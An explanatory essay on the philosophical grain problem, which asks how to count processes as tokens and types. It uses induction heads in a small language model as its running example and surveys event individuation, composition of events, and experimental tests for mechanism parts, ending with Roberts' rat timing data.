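# The grain problem for processes and subsystems: how to tell one process from two, in minds, mechanisms and neural networks

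## What is the grain problem, and how do tokens and types differ?

The grain problem is the difficulty of saying how many processes a complex activity contains, and of what kinds. A process is an activity that unfolds over time and turns some starting conditions into some result: digesting a meal, choosing a partner, adding two numbers. Almost any such activity admits a description as one process and another description as several smaller ones. Digestion is one thing a body does, or it is chewing, then dissolving, then absorbing. Grain is the fineness of the division, so a coarse grain has a few large units and a fine grain has many small ones. Philosophers, psychologists and the researchers who take artificial neural networks apart all run into the problem, usually when two of them have counted differently and neither can say what would make the other wrong. (The name also belongs to an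 unrelated puzzle, which Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem*, credits to Wilfrid Sellars: why a violin note sounds so smooth when the brain activity behind it is so jagged.)

### A model that copies

A small language model is a good test case because every step in it is arithmetic that anyone can inspect. A language model is a program that scores every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next in a text. These words and pieces are called text units here, because the machine-learning term, "tokens", already has a different meaning in philosophy. Suppose a text contains "Mara Voss" and, some sentences later, "Mara" again. The model then gives "Voss" a high score. Similarly, after "gate 7 ... gate", it gives "7" a high score. In the usual shorthand, the model completes A B ... A with B.

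The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. The constants in these calculations, called weights, come from training on text, not from a programmer. The calculations run in stages called layers. Each text unit starts as a list of numbers, and each layer uses these lists to calculate what to add to them. After the last layer, a final step turns the list at the last position into scores. One run from text to scores is called a forward pass.

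Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each attention layer has several, which run in parallel. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a head's work separates cleanly into where it reads from and what it carries. The head determines where to read by computing a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position so far. The positions whose keys best match the query get the largest weights. The head determines what to carry by computing a "value" at each position and summing the values using these weights. The result at position $i$ is $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value there. The head then writes a transformed version of $r_i$ into the list at position $i$.

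Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied networks with nothing in them but attention heads, in one or two layers. In the two-layer networks they found this arrangement:

1. A head in the first layer reads, at every position, from the position just before it. The list at "Voss" now contains a mark that amounts to "preceded by Mara".
2. At the final "Mara", a head in the second layer computes a query that matches keys with the mark "preceded by Mara". The best match is at "Voss". The head copies "Voss" from there, and its score goes up.

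The first is a previous-token head, and the second is an induction head. The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the mark has to be in place before the second head computes its keys. To check that the network had not just memorised common phrases, Elhage and colleagues gave it a string of random text units repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right place to copy from.

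### One run, or two runs compared

The token question is whether the single forward pass that ended in "Voss" contained two processes, a marking and a looking-up, or one act of copying. The type question is whether the same kind of process happened in that pass and in the one that ended in "7".

The terms "type" and "token" come from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who introduced them in 1906 by counting words on a page. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, uses a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" It contains four words if one counts every inscription, but two if one counts "homework" once. The four inscriptions are tokens, which are particular things or events with a place and a time, and the two words are types, which can occur repeatedly. Nobody gets confused about the note, because everyone can hear both senses of "word". Liebesman imagines a variant of English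 with separate terms, "wordo" for the tokens and "wordy" for the types. No such pair exists for "process", and people switch between the two meanings of "how many processes?" without noticing.

Suppose the model reads a longer text in which it copies three times: two names and one digit. The counts come out like this.

| | Copying a name and copying a digit are the same kind | They are different kinds |
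|---|---|---|
| **Each repeat contains one act of copying** | 3 processes, 1 type | 3 processes, 2 types |
| **Each repeat contains a marking and a looking-up** | 6 processes, 2 types | 6 processes, 4 types |

Each of the four positions is self-consistent, so choosing a row does not determine the column. Other counts are also possible. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of every attention head as moving information. Sorting by that very broad kind gives six processes of a single type in the bottom row.

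Heads can combine in several ways, one of which seems to turn two heads into one. Suppose the first head carries information from position 1 to position 2, and the second head carries the same information on to position 3. Multiplying out the two steps gives a result with exactly the form of a single head. Its reading pattern is the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ of the two heads' patterns, and its effect on what it carries is also a product. Elhage and colleagues write that such a pair acts "more like a single unit". In the induction pair, however, the first head's output changes where the second head reads, so this kind of multiplication can't reduce the two heads to one.

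That algebraic fact is solid, and it supports the bottom row. So does the fact that the first head writes its mark at every position, whether or not the text repeats. But the algebra shows only that no single head could do the pair's work, and a single activity can require several steps, as baking a loaf does. The top row may therefore still be right, if it is read as claiming that there is one process with two parts.

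Researchers' usage does not settle the question. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first introduce the induction head as a whole circuit (a set of components that together produce some behaviour) and then apply the name to the second head alone. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) builds a toy version from two heads in different layers and calls the result a single "virtual induction head". Counting two heads is also a simplification. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a software bug behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which reads from the last several text units. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that the connections between previous-token heads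 and induction heads are partly redundant.

The simplest argument for treating the columns as a single kind is that the rule applies whatever A and B are. It covers "Mara Voss", "gate 7" and random text units alike, as Olsson and colleagues stress.

Elhage and colleagues wanted an automatic test for "copying", but the term has no agreed definition. They settled on checking whether the eigenvalues are positive for the matrix that links what a head reads to the scores it changes. Positive eigenvalues mean, very roughly, that groups of text units raise their own scores. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Yet a matrix can pass while lowering the scores of some of the units it is supposed to copy. In somewhat larger models, they had also seen heads that carry over only a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and they were inclined to call that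 copying too.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) offers something closer to evidence for two kinds. The researchers ranked the heads of several models twice, once by how much each head helps to copy single text units and once by how much it helps to copy whole concepts, such as an entity whose name spans several units. They then ablated the top heads on each list. Ablating a component means switching it off or replacing its activity, and here the researchers replaced each head's activity with its average over 1,024 random documents. The concept heads were vital for "fuzzy" copying, which depends on word meaning, and the other heads mattered for verbatim copying. A long surname often takes up several text units and a digit only one, so a model may well copy them by different routes.

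A further question is whether processes that reach the same result by different routes belong to different types. Two people who reach the same total, one on an abacus and one on paper, have both added, though by different methods. Epistemologists call a closely related difficulty the generality problem.

### Two meanings of "coarser"

Copying is coarser than marking because marking is part of copying. This relation is called composition. "The model copied Voss" is also coarser than a printout of every number in the forward pass, but because it describes the same event in less detail. This is called coarse-graining, which treats many fine states as one.

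The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "level" for both. The philosopher of neuroscience Craver argues in *Levels* that the word covers several different relations, and that people apply it to types and tokens, objects and activities, as if it always meant the same thing. The section *Parts and wholes* covers the relation between what a whole does and what one of its parts does, as when a kidney helps keep an animal's blood at the right concentration. The section before it, *Size levels*, touches on realization, the relation between a higher-level property and the lower-level property that underlies it. On most accounts, a single object or event has both properties, so realization is not a relation between a part and a whole.

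A rough test is to hold the finer item fixed and ask whether the coarser one could still change. If we switch off the second head and leave the first alone, the mark is still there at "Voss", but this pair no longer copies anything. So the marking is a part of the copying, not a detailed description of it. By contrast, fixing every number in the forward pass settles whether the model copied "Voss", although many different sets of numbers would count as copying it.

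A description can leave out detail without merging steps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the induction pair to a computer program that stores a value in a variable and reads it back later. The comparison drops nearly all the numbers but keeps both steps. A less detailed description, "the model outputs whatever followed A last time", omits the steps too, though the network still carries them out. So a person who says there is only one process at a coarse grain might mean a whole with two parts, or might only have chosen a description without enough detail to show them.

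A similar mistake with types is to confuse a subkind of a process with a component of it. Copying names is a subkind of copying, because every act of copying a name is an act of copying. Looking up is a component kind, because look-ups are steps in copying but are not themselves acts of copying. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog post about a 1999 argument by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, gives the series vision, colour vision, trichromatic vision, normal trichromatic vision. Each entry is a subkind of the one before. Detecting edges would not belong in that series, however specific it is, because it is a step in seeing rather than a kind of vision. In the table, dividing copying into subkinds corresponds to moving right, which leaves the number of processes unchanged, while dividing it into steps corresponds to moving down, which doubles the number.

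### Why the count matters

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether human thinking is one kind of process or two, quick intuition and slow deliberation. In 2021 Wim De Neys proposed that they stop, because no evidence could settle the question and the answer didn't matter. Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, replies that it must matter, because a science of behaviour generalises by sorting processes into types. Dewey also points out that the choice is between one type and three, since both camps accept one broad type, thinking that yields judgements, and the two-process camp adds two subtypes to it. Whoever adds types has to justify them.

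A theory can also depend on a number that it gives no way to determine. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind consists of many specialised devices, each of which evolved to solve one ancestral problem. The number of devices therefore depends on how the problems are counted. *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* (Atkinson and Wheeler, 2003) discusses an objection to this view that Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths called the "grain problem". Choosing a mate might be one problem or several, such as finding someone with good reproductive prospects and finding a good parent. Good prospects can be divided further into youth, health and status. If no grain explains more than the others, the number of devices that the theory predicts is arbitrary.

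On one reading of the objection, finding the devices first and using them to count the problems ruins the explanation, because the problem was meant to explain the device but can then no longer be described without mentioning it. Atkinson and Wheeler think that evolutionary psychologists can live with this difficulty, but that it goes deeper than Sterelny and Griffiths saw.

The grain problem also arises in neural networks, even though all their parts can be inspected. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't correspond to any recognisable function. A researcher has to choose units before saying what any of them does, and the choice affects which unit is credited with an effect. Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models and found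 that in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, fell sharply. But Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads in a two-layer model as "totally reliant" on a previous-token head. The mechanism could therefore be the induction head alone, with the previous-token head supplying its input, or it could be the two heads together. Switching off the induction head would impair in-context learning in either case, so the experiment cannot decide between them.

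Olsson and colleagues also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" account for most in-context learning in large models. These circuits would match similar text units as well as identical ones. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, but more data of that sort would not be enough to settle the claim, because it depends on how similar two mechanisms must be to count as one kind. If any matching followed by any copying counts, verbatim and fuzzy copying have a common cause, and the separate heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* are two versions of it. If the kind is defined more narrowly, that paper's ablations are evidence of two causes.

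## When are two events parts of one larger process?

Philosophers have mostly argued about the token question using examples of human action, usually a shooting. Smith curls his finger around a trigger, the gun fires, and Jones dies hours later. So Smith has curled his finger, fired a gun and killed Jones. These might be three acts, one act under three descriptions, or one long act with shorter ones inside it.

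### Three ways to count a shooting

On the coarse view, which Donald Davidson defended, Smith performed one action, moving his finger. "Firing the gun" and "killing Jones" also describe that movement because of what it caused. In 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), Davidson proposed that events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. By this rule, moving his finger and killing Jones are one event, since the same decision led to both and the same death followed. But a metal ball that heats up while it spins undergoes two events, because a flame may cause the heating and a push the spinning.

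The rule is circular because causes and effects are themselves events, so checking whether two events have the same effects already requires a way to tell whether events are the same. W. V. Quine raised this objection, and in 1985 Davidson switched to the rule Quine preferred, that events are the same if and only if they occur in the same place at the same time. But the ball heats and spins in the same place at the same time, so under this rule the heating and the spinning are a single event. *The Ontology of Events* rejects the new rule for that reason.

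The new rule also leaves the shooting case undecided until we specify when a killing takes place. Goldman's *Action and Crime* describes problems with both possible answers. If the killing ends when the finger stops moving, then Jones died several hours after Smith killed him, which, as Judith Thomson pointed out, is a strange thing to say. If the killing lasts until Jones dies, it outlasts the finger movement and cannot be the same event. This answer also implies that a queen who poisons someone and dies before he does is still killing him after her own death.

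Jaegwon Kim divides events much more finely. For Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time, written $[x, P, t]$, and two events are the same only if all three entries match. Smith's acts of curling his finger, firing the gun and killing Jones each have a different property in the middle slot, so they are three different acts, whatever their times.

Goldman holds a similar view of acts, and one of his best arguments relies on the word "by". Smith killed Jones by firing a gun. If the killing and the movement of Smith's finger were the same act, then Smith also moved his finger by firing the gun, which is absurd. A defender of the coarse view can reply that "by" connects descriptions, not acts. Another of Goldman's arguments doesn't depend on the word. Ned's piano playing sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. Goldman argues that Ned's playing caused Molly to wake,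 but his putting Dolly to sleep did not. If these were the same act, they would have the same effects.

An obvious objection to the fine view is that it finds far too many acts. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, Kim has to recognise a kissing, a tender kissing, a kissing on the cheek and so on, although John kissed Mary only once. Goldman answers that there was exactly one act of the type *kissing*. There was also one act of the type *kissing tenderly*, but that is not a second kissing. So a count of acts means little until someone specifies which type of act to count. This answer seems right, but it also shows that the fine view does little to identify the steps of a process. Kim's rule separates chewing from dissolving, but it also separates chewing from chewing slowly, and only the first pair are stages of a larger process.

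Thomson's view does better here. She treats the killing as a whole whose parts include the finger movement and later events up to Jones's death. So the killing is neither identical to the finger movement nor a separate act that happens alongside it. She has to accept that the queen's act of killing continues after the queen is dead. That sounds less strange if one thinks about the process instead of the person, since a landslide goes on after the hiker who started it has left.

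Goldman's view also allows for a whole. He arranges Smith's acts in a tree, with the finger movement at the root and, above it, the acts Smith did by moving his finger. He suggests that what the coarse view calls "one act" is either the root or the entire tree. Criminal law seems to need both ways of counting. Nobody should be punished for both battery and aggravated battery because of one punch, but if Smith kills two people with one bullet, it is natural to say that he committed two offences.

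### Does every pair of events make a larger one?

Thomson's view assumes that the finger movement and the death are parts of a common whole. *The Ontology of Events* asks when events compose a further event, adapting a question that Peter van Inwagen asked about objects. The possible answers are "always", "never" and "sometimes". The paper dismisses "never" because there are football games, and they have quarters. It dismisses "always", the view that any events whatever compose a further event, because no event consists of the author's latest sneeze and the construction of the Eiffel Tower.

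The second dismissal is too quick, because someone who accepts every combination can agree that the sneeze-and-tower event is useless, and explain that people have no word for it because nobody needs one. But accepting every combination doesn't solve the token problem, since it makes "these two events are parts of one event" true of every pair and therefore uninformative. Its defenders still have to say which wholes are worth recognising, just as those who think only some events compose a whole have to say which ones do. Both sides need a criterion, and they can choose from the same candidates.

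An event that is part of a larger process must occur within the region of space and time that the process occupies. This isn't enough, because a butterfly's wingbeats over the pitch during a football game are not part of the game.

### What could hold a process together

Causal connection, a natural candidate for what makes two events parts of one process, seems neither sufficient nor necessary. Pemberton (2019), in *Individuating processes*, asks whether a match flame is the same fire as a forest fire if the match lit a cigarette whose glowing butt later started the forest fire. Causes link the flame to the forest fire, but they also link the match to the factory that made it. Mellor (1998), in *Events and things*, notes that causation and contiguity can connect one event to two successors, as when a cell divides, so following these links may lead to more than one later thing. The parts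 of a process also don't always cause each other, as the three notes of a piano chord show.

Continuity is a slightly better test. Suppose someone sees a bush fire in one place and later sees one in another. *Processes as variable embodiments* (Guarino and Guizzardi 2024) takes this case from Rowland Stout. It seems to be the same fire if the burning never stopped in between. Guarino and Guizzardi use a similar rule, temporal contiguity, for uniform processes such as the movement of a train. But a runner who stops for a drink can resume the same run. They account for this by saying that her intention to keep running lasts through the gap. The rule can also treat two processes as one. A chrysalis turns into a butterfly without a break, and Pemberton finds it unclear whether they are one process or two.

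A shared subject is a weaker connection between two events. In an example from *The Ontology of Events*, a student plays online poker during a metaphysics class. The class and the game involve the same student at the same time and place, but they have no part in common.

A common outcome explains some cases that continuity does not. Filling a coffee pot, spooning in the powder and lighting the stove are dissimilar steps, and there can be pauses between them, but they all help to produce coffee. For processes that reach an endpoint through dissimilar steps, such as digestion, Guarino and Guizzardi count an event as a part if it contributes causally to the endpoint, or if someone intends it to. This criterion is probably the most useful of the candidates, but it includes too much. Jones's birth would be part of the process of his dying, because it contributed to his death. And if two poisoners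 who have never met each give the same victim half of a lethal dose, their acts have a common outcome, but it would be odd to call them one poisoning. The criterion also doesn't apply to processes without an endpoint, such as a hurricane. Guarino and Guizzardi say that a hurricane's events belong together because they fit a known pattern.

The last candidate is a power or function that the whole exercises. *The Ontology of Events* proposes that events compose a further event if the whole has causes or effects that the collection of parts lacks. In its example, a man drinks a coffee in 25 sips. The state of his brain and body just before each sip causes that sip, but his desire to write a paper and his belief that coffee would wake him up cause the drinking as a whole. However, the desire presumably contributed to each sip as well. The paper offers the proposal only as a promising strategy.

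Pemberton's biological example is more convincing. Strings of protein in the wall of a nerve cell shift, opening or closing a pore for sodium ions. Considered alone, these are many small movements. Their role in the firing of the cell helps to justify treating them as one process, the opening or closing of a sodium gate.

Pemberton surveyed how scientists describe processes and collected eleven criteria that go beyond function alone. They cover a process's parts, how these are arranged and how they change; whether it runs to an end or keeps going; what it starts from, takes in, gives off and leaves behind; how it maintains itself; its role in a larger process; its context; and its phases. This is a good checklist for describing a process, but it includes no rule for which criterion takes priority when they conflict, as they do over the butterfly. His conclusion that a part and its whole can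 both be genuine units is more helpful. A process can have other processes as parts, so biologists don't have to decide whether the cell or the organism is the real individual. Many metaphysicians have encouraged that question by holding that an individual cannot have other individuals as parts.

None of the five candidates works for every process, and it may be a mistake to expect one to. For Guarino and Guizzardi, what holds a process together depends on its kind: contiguity for a moving train, intention for a run, a result for digestion, a pattern for a hurricane. They accept that this makes processes partly products of how people think, "cognitively carved out of events". So we can't completely settle whether two events belong to the same process (the token question) before we say what kind of process it is (the type question).

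### Building a process from simple changes

Formal ontologies do the opposite and start from the smallest pieces. A formal ontology is a set of categories with logical rules, which lets different databases describe the same things consistently. *Two Approaches to the Identity of Processes in BFO* (Toyoshima and Barton, 2023) uses a common one, Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), and begins with two sorts of simple process. One is a change in a single feature of an object, such as its temperature, and two such changes are the same if they concern the same feature over the same time. The other is a change in the positions of an object's parts, and two of these are the same if they have the same participants and the same time. Any larger process is a sum of simple processes, and two sums are the same if they contain the same simple processes. A dinner, for instance, might be the sum of the movements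 of cutlery, food and diners, plus some changes in the quality of the food.

The rules separate the ball's heating from its spinning, which Davidson's later rule could not do. But if the ball spins while flying through the air, the rules as they stand count the spin and the flight as one process, because both are changes of position with the same participant over the same time. Toyoshima and Barton raise a different problem. A document can change as people edit it, and in their framework this change is not identical to any sum of simple processes. They conclude that their hypothesis is false as first stated and suggest adding more sorts of simple process.

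Their rule for sums also doesn't answer the question about composition. It gives the condition for two lists of changes to describe the same sum, but it doesn't explain why the list should include the cutlery and not a passing car.

They offer an alternative based on dispositions, which are tendencies such as a glass's fragility. On this approach, every process realises some disposition, as shattering realises fragility, and processes are the same if they realise the same dispositions at the same times. This is close to the functional candidate, and it can unify processes that have gaps. Breakfast, lunch and dinner might be one interrupted process that realises a single disposition to eat. But they might equally realise three dispositions, to eat in the morning, at noon and in the evening, so to count the processes we first have to count the dispositions.

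### Why half an omelette-making is not an omelette-making

The parts of a process can also differ in kind from the whole. In *Complex procedures instantiated by their proper parts*, Hennig asks how many actions it takes to make an omelette. The common-sense answer is about six, including beating the eggs, heating the butter and folding. None of these is itself making an omelette. Similarly, winning a football match involves many kicks but doesn't involve winning smaller football matches.

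Some processes have a built-in endpoint that defines their kind, so a part that stops short of the endpoint is not a process of that kind. Running has no built-in endpoint, so most stretches of a run are also running. This holds only down to a certain size. For example, lifting one foot is part of a stroll but is not itself a stroll. A process with an endpoint can also have a part of the same kind, as when someone reads a book that contains another book.

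This affects how we count processes. We can count omelette-makings by counting omelettes, but running has no such natural unit, and any stretch of it divides into as many shorter stretches as we like. Toyoshima and Barton accept that a single walk contains infinitely many walks. They don't consider this a problem, because all of these walks are parts of the one walk.

When a cook breaks the first egg for an omelette, she is already making an omelette, even if she never finishes it. Hennig infers that the egg-breaking is, at that moment, an instance of omelette-making. He even concludes that a particular omelette-making doesn't really have parts, and that only the recipe does. But the example requires only that the egg-breaking be part of an omelette-making that is under way. Guarino and Guizzardi can say this because, on their account, a process at any moment consists of what has happened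 in it so far, and it gains parts as it goes on.

### Functions and physical events

If functions help to determine the boundaries of processes, that is a problem for token physicalism, a popular way of connecting biology and psychology to physics. Token physicalism holds that every particular mental or biological event is identical to some particular physical event, even if mental and biological types don't match physical types. A particular headache, for example, would be a particular event in the brain. If this is right, one could in principle settle how many mental or biological events there are by counting the physical events.

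Token physicalism requires a way to identify biological processes physically, without mentioning what they are for. *Token physicalism and functional individuation* argues that biology doesn't allow this, because biologists identify many processes by their function. For example, they identify a heartbeat as a pumping of blood. The muscle's contraction produces heat and a thump as well as pressure, and physics gives no reason to leave the heat and the thump out of the event. Including them adds details that are irrelevant to pumping, but the only reason to exclude them is the heartbeat's function.

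The paper's other argument uses sortalism, the view that a claim of the form "this is the same as that" needs a kind to determine what counts as being the same. Functional and physical kinds set different conditions for sameness. The same heartbeat could perhaps have occurred if a few molecules had moved differently, but the same collection of molecular movements could not have.

A follower of Davidson can reply that there is just one event, with a functional description and a physical one, but then the heat and the thump are parts of the heartbeat. The better reply, which the paper itself recommends, is to give up identity and keep composition. The heartbeat consists entirely of physical events, and its function determines which ones. Some physicalists already allow for this. Schneider's *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity* describes them as holding that every particular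 thing is physical or "fully composed of physical particulars".

*Why functionalism is a form of token dualism* makes the harsher objection that if functional kinds don't reduce to physical kinds, every token of a functional kind involves some non-physical fact. This would be a problem for physicalism, and switching from identity to composition would not obviously solve it. But the number of heartbeats would be the same, so the answer to the token problem can stay the same.

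### The copying model again

The small language model first marks "Voss" as "preceded by Mara" and later looks up that mark. These two steps do well on the remaining criteria. The mark guides the look-up, both steps help raise the score of "Voss", and together they do something that neither does alone. They also belong to the same forward pass, but so does everything else the model calculated, so having the same subject connects them as weakly here as it did in the poker player's case.

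So there is a good case that the pass contained one act of copying with two processes as parts. If so, "the model copied the name by marking and looking up" resembles "she played the chord by playing C, E and G". Goldman distinguishes the chord case from killing by firing a gun because the notes make up the chord. And if *The Ontology of Events* is right that a part cannot cause its own whole, the marking caused the looking-up but not the copying.

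A cook who breaks an egg in order to make an omelette is already making the omelette. It is less clear that copying is already under way when the previous-token head writes its mark. The head writes these marks in every text, including those in which "Mara" never comes back, and nothing in a particular text directs the mark towards a later copy.

The outer boundary of the copying is harder to find. The previous-token head also marked every other text unit with what preceded it. The induction head compared its query with those marks too, and a second good match would have drawn some of its attention away from "Voss", so the marks are harder to exclude than the butterfly over the pitch. The initial step that turned the text into numbers and the final step that turned numbers into scores also contributed to the result. If every contribution counts, the copying includes much of the forward pass.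 A functional criterion gives a smaller process, but only once we specify what the copying does and how much to treat as background conditions. Philosophers of mechanisms have proposed finding such boundaries by experiment, by changing the part to see whether the whole changes, and vice versa.

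## Can experiments show where one process ends and another begins?

Experimenters can test whether a smaller activity is part of a larger one, for example whether the firing of a nerve cell is part of a worm's retreat. They can also test whether two activities within a process are distinct, for example whether a hungry rat's sense of time is separate from whatever controls how fast it presses a lever. Both tests use interventions, which are deliberate changes to one variable, made to see what else changes.

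### Changing the part, then the whole

Craver proposed a test for parts in 2007, under the name mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, state it as three conditions that together are enough to show that an activity X is a working part of a larger activity Y:

1. Whatever does X is a part of whatever does Y.
2. Some change to X changes Y.
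3. Some change to Y changes X.

Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. The worm has many parts, so the first condition rules out few candidates. To find out whether a touch-sensitive neuron contributes to the retreat, biologists can silence it and see whether the worm still retreats when touched, or stimulate it and see whether the worm retreats without a touch. In both cases they change the part and observe the whole. They can also change the whole and observe the part, by touching the worm and recording whether the neuron fires.

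Requiring both directions is supposed to keep out things that merely accompany a process. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, so changing the whole changes the part. Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanism because preventing the increase would not stop people from doing the task. But Craver's rule excludes a part only if it fails in both directions, and blood flow fails in only one. Craver and colleagues accept that such cases are indeterminate.

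Michael Baumgartner and several co-authors raise a more serious objection to the third condition, about what counts as a clean intervention. Craver borrowed the standard from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y, roughly, if one can change Y through an intervention on X that doesn't affect Y by any other route. A drug that separately relieves fever and pain, for instance, can't show that fever causes pain.

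Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, explain why no experiment that changes a whole to see what happens to its parts can meet this standard, even with better equipment. The worm's retreat consists of what its neurons, muscles and other parts do, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Anything that changes the retreat therefore changes some part directly, not as a result of changing the retreat.

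In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini replies that scientists perform these manipulations all the time, so the objection must contain a mistake. If he pushes a cart full of groceries, he also pushes the groceries, with a single push. Beate Krickel answers in the comments that the number of routes doesn't matter. The push unavoidably changes two variables, neither of which causes the other, and the original standard forbids that. One could relax the standard for a whole and its parts, but then an experimenter would need to know that the neuron was part of the retreat before she could tell whether her experiment met the standard, and the experiment was supposed to establish whether the neuron was part of it.

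### Changing the input instead

Craver and colleagues accept that the old formulation was misleading, and revise it to match what biologists do. Because biologists touch the worm's head rather than changing the retreat directly, Craver and colleagues redescribe the retreat as a process that begins with an input, the touch, and ends with an output, the backward movement. Experimenters then have to show that blocking the neuron while touching the worm alters the output, that stimulating the neuron produces the output, and that touching the worm makes the neuron fire when the worm retreats. These are ordinary causal experiments, and together they are evidence that the neuron's activity lies causally between the touch and the movement.

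The neuron must also do the same thing in each experiment. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but an experimenter gets the worm to turn by making the neuron fire steadily at 80 spikes per second. Both count loosely as "activating" the neuron, but the bursts might play no part in causing the turn. Craver and colleagues therefore require the activities to be of the same kind and of overlapping strength, though they admit they have no account of what makes two activities the same kind.

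So the type question comes up inside a test for parts, and it also comes up because nobody can rerun a particular retreat with the neuron silenced. Baumgartner and Casini point out that these methods apply to repeatable kinds of event. The experiments show that firing of this kind is generally part of retreats of this kind, and a biologist has to infer that the same was true of the retreat she saw this morning.

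The repaired test can also give a wrong answer. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case with two routes from input to output, one through a component P and the other through a component Q. How P behaves depends on the background conditions, of which there are three:

- In the first, P is on whatever the input, and the output needs both P and Q. Blocking P stops the output.
- In the second, the output needs only P, which the input doesn't affect. Switching P on produces the output.
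- In the third, the input switches P on, but the output depends only on Q.

If an experimenter did the blocking under the first condition, the stimulating under the second and the recording under the third, they would conclude that P lies between input and output, even though the input doesn't affect the output through P under any of the three. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by keeping the conditions fixed, blocking the route through Q and checking whether the input still affects the output.

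A part can also fail the test. Both kidneys normally help regulate the concentration of a person's blood, but if one is lost, the other compensates. Craver and colleagues allow for this by making their test sufficient but not necessary for being a part, so it can never rule anything out. They also want to count the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle as part of the process by which pedalling moves the bicycle, although pedalling has no effect on the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that if stable background conditions like this are parts, it is hard to see why gravity isn't one.

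They also object that the repair turns the relation between part and whole into an ordinary causal one. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches the same conclusion by examining experiments on the nerve impulse. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped that explaining a thing by its parts was a special, non-causal kind of explanation. It matters less for counting processes, because whatever carries an influence from the start of a process to its end is a good candidate for one of its steps.

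For counting processes, the bigger limitation is that someone has to choose the start and end before doing the experiments. In the small language model that copies "Voss" after the second "Mara", attention heads never read ahead, so nothing later in the text can affect the "preceded by Mara" mark at "Voss". If the copying starts with the second "Mara", changing that input leaves the mark as it was, so the marking doesn't lie between input and output. If the input is the whole text, changing the first "Mara" changes the mark, so the marking does lie between them. Switching off the previous-token head disrupts the copying whichever input is chosen.

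Physical boundaries don't settle where a mechanism ends. Kaiser notes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that the mechanism by which a muscle fibre contracts includes neurotransmitters outside the fibre's membrane. Another idea, related to what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, is to draw the line where interactions become weak, but someone still has to decide how weak they must be.

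Baumgartner and Casini turn their objection into a criterion in their No De-Coupling theory, which identifies parts by the impossibility of a clean intervention. Activities located within Y are parts of Y if they form a set with nothing superfluous and every cause of Y that anyone can find also directly changes at least one of them. Both kidneys qualify, but the bicycle's bracket does not. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, argue that this theory fits laboratory research on memory better than mutual manipulability does. The evidence is never complete, since the next cause someone tries might change Y alone, but the evidence for most scientific generalisations is also incomplete. The theory is less useful for finding the edges of a process, because it requires a part to lie within the region that the whole occupies and so takes that region as given.

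### Changing one part and not the other

Psychologists often know where a process starts and ends, because a stimulus appears and a person presses a key, but they can't see how many steps lie in between. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) divides such processes by a criterion called separate modifiability. Two parts, A and B, are distinct, or "modules", if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter looks for one factor that affects A but not B, and another that affects B but not A.

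Experimenters observe a mental process only through something it affects, such as the time a person takes to respond. A measure is pure if it reflects just one part of the process and composite if it reflects several. To show that parts A and B are separate using a pure measure of each, the experimenter has to find that factor F changes A's measure but not B's, and that factor G changes B's but not A's. The first result alone would prove little, because B's measure might be too insensitive to register any change. Finding that G changes B's measure mostly removes that worry.

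Seth Roberts did a neat experiment of this sort in 1981. He used ten rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Each trial began with a light or a sound. On some trials, the first press after a fixed time earned food. On the others no food came, and the signal stayed on for two or three minutes. The rats then pressed faster and faster until about the time when food would have been available, and after that they slowed down. Roberts took two measures from this rise and fall. The time of the peak was his measure of the rat's internal clock, and the pressing rate at the peak was his measure of the process that controls responding. Sternberg gives the results as follows:

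| Change | Effect on time of peak | Effect on peak rate (presses per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Food available after 40 seconds instead of 20 | 20 ± 1 seconds | −1.3 ± 2.5 |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | 1.1 ± 1.0 seconds | 42 ± 5 |

Roberts could therefore change the time of the peak without changing its height, and change its height with little effect on its time. Interrupting the signal early in a trial also changed only the time of the peak, and feeding the rats before the session changed only the rate.

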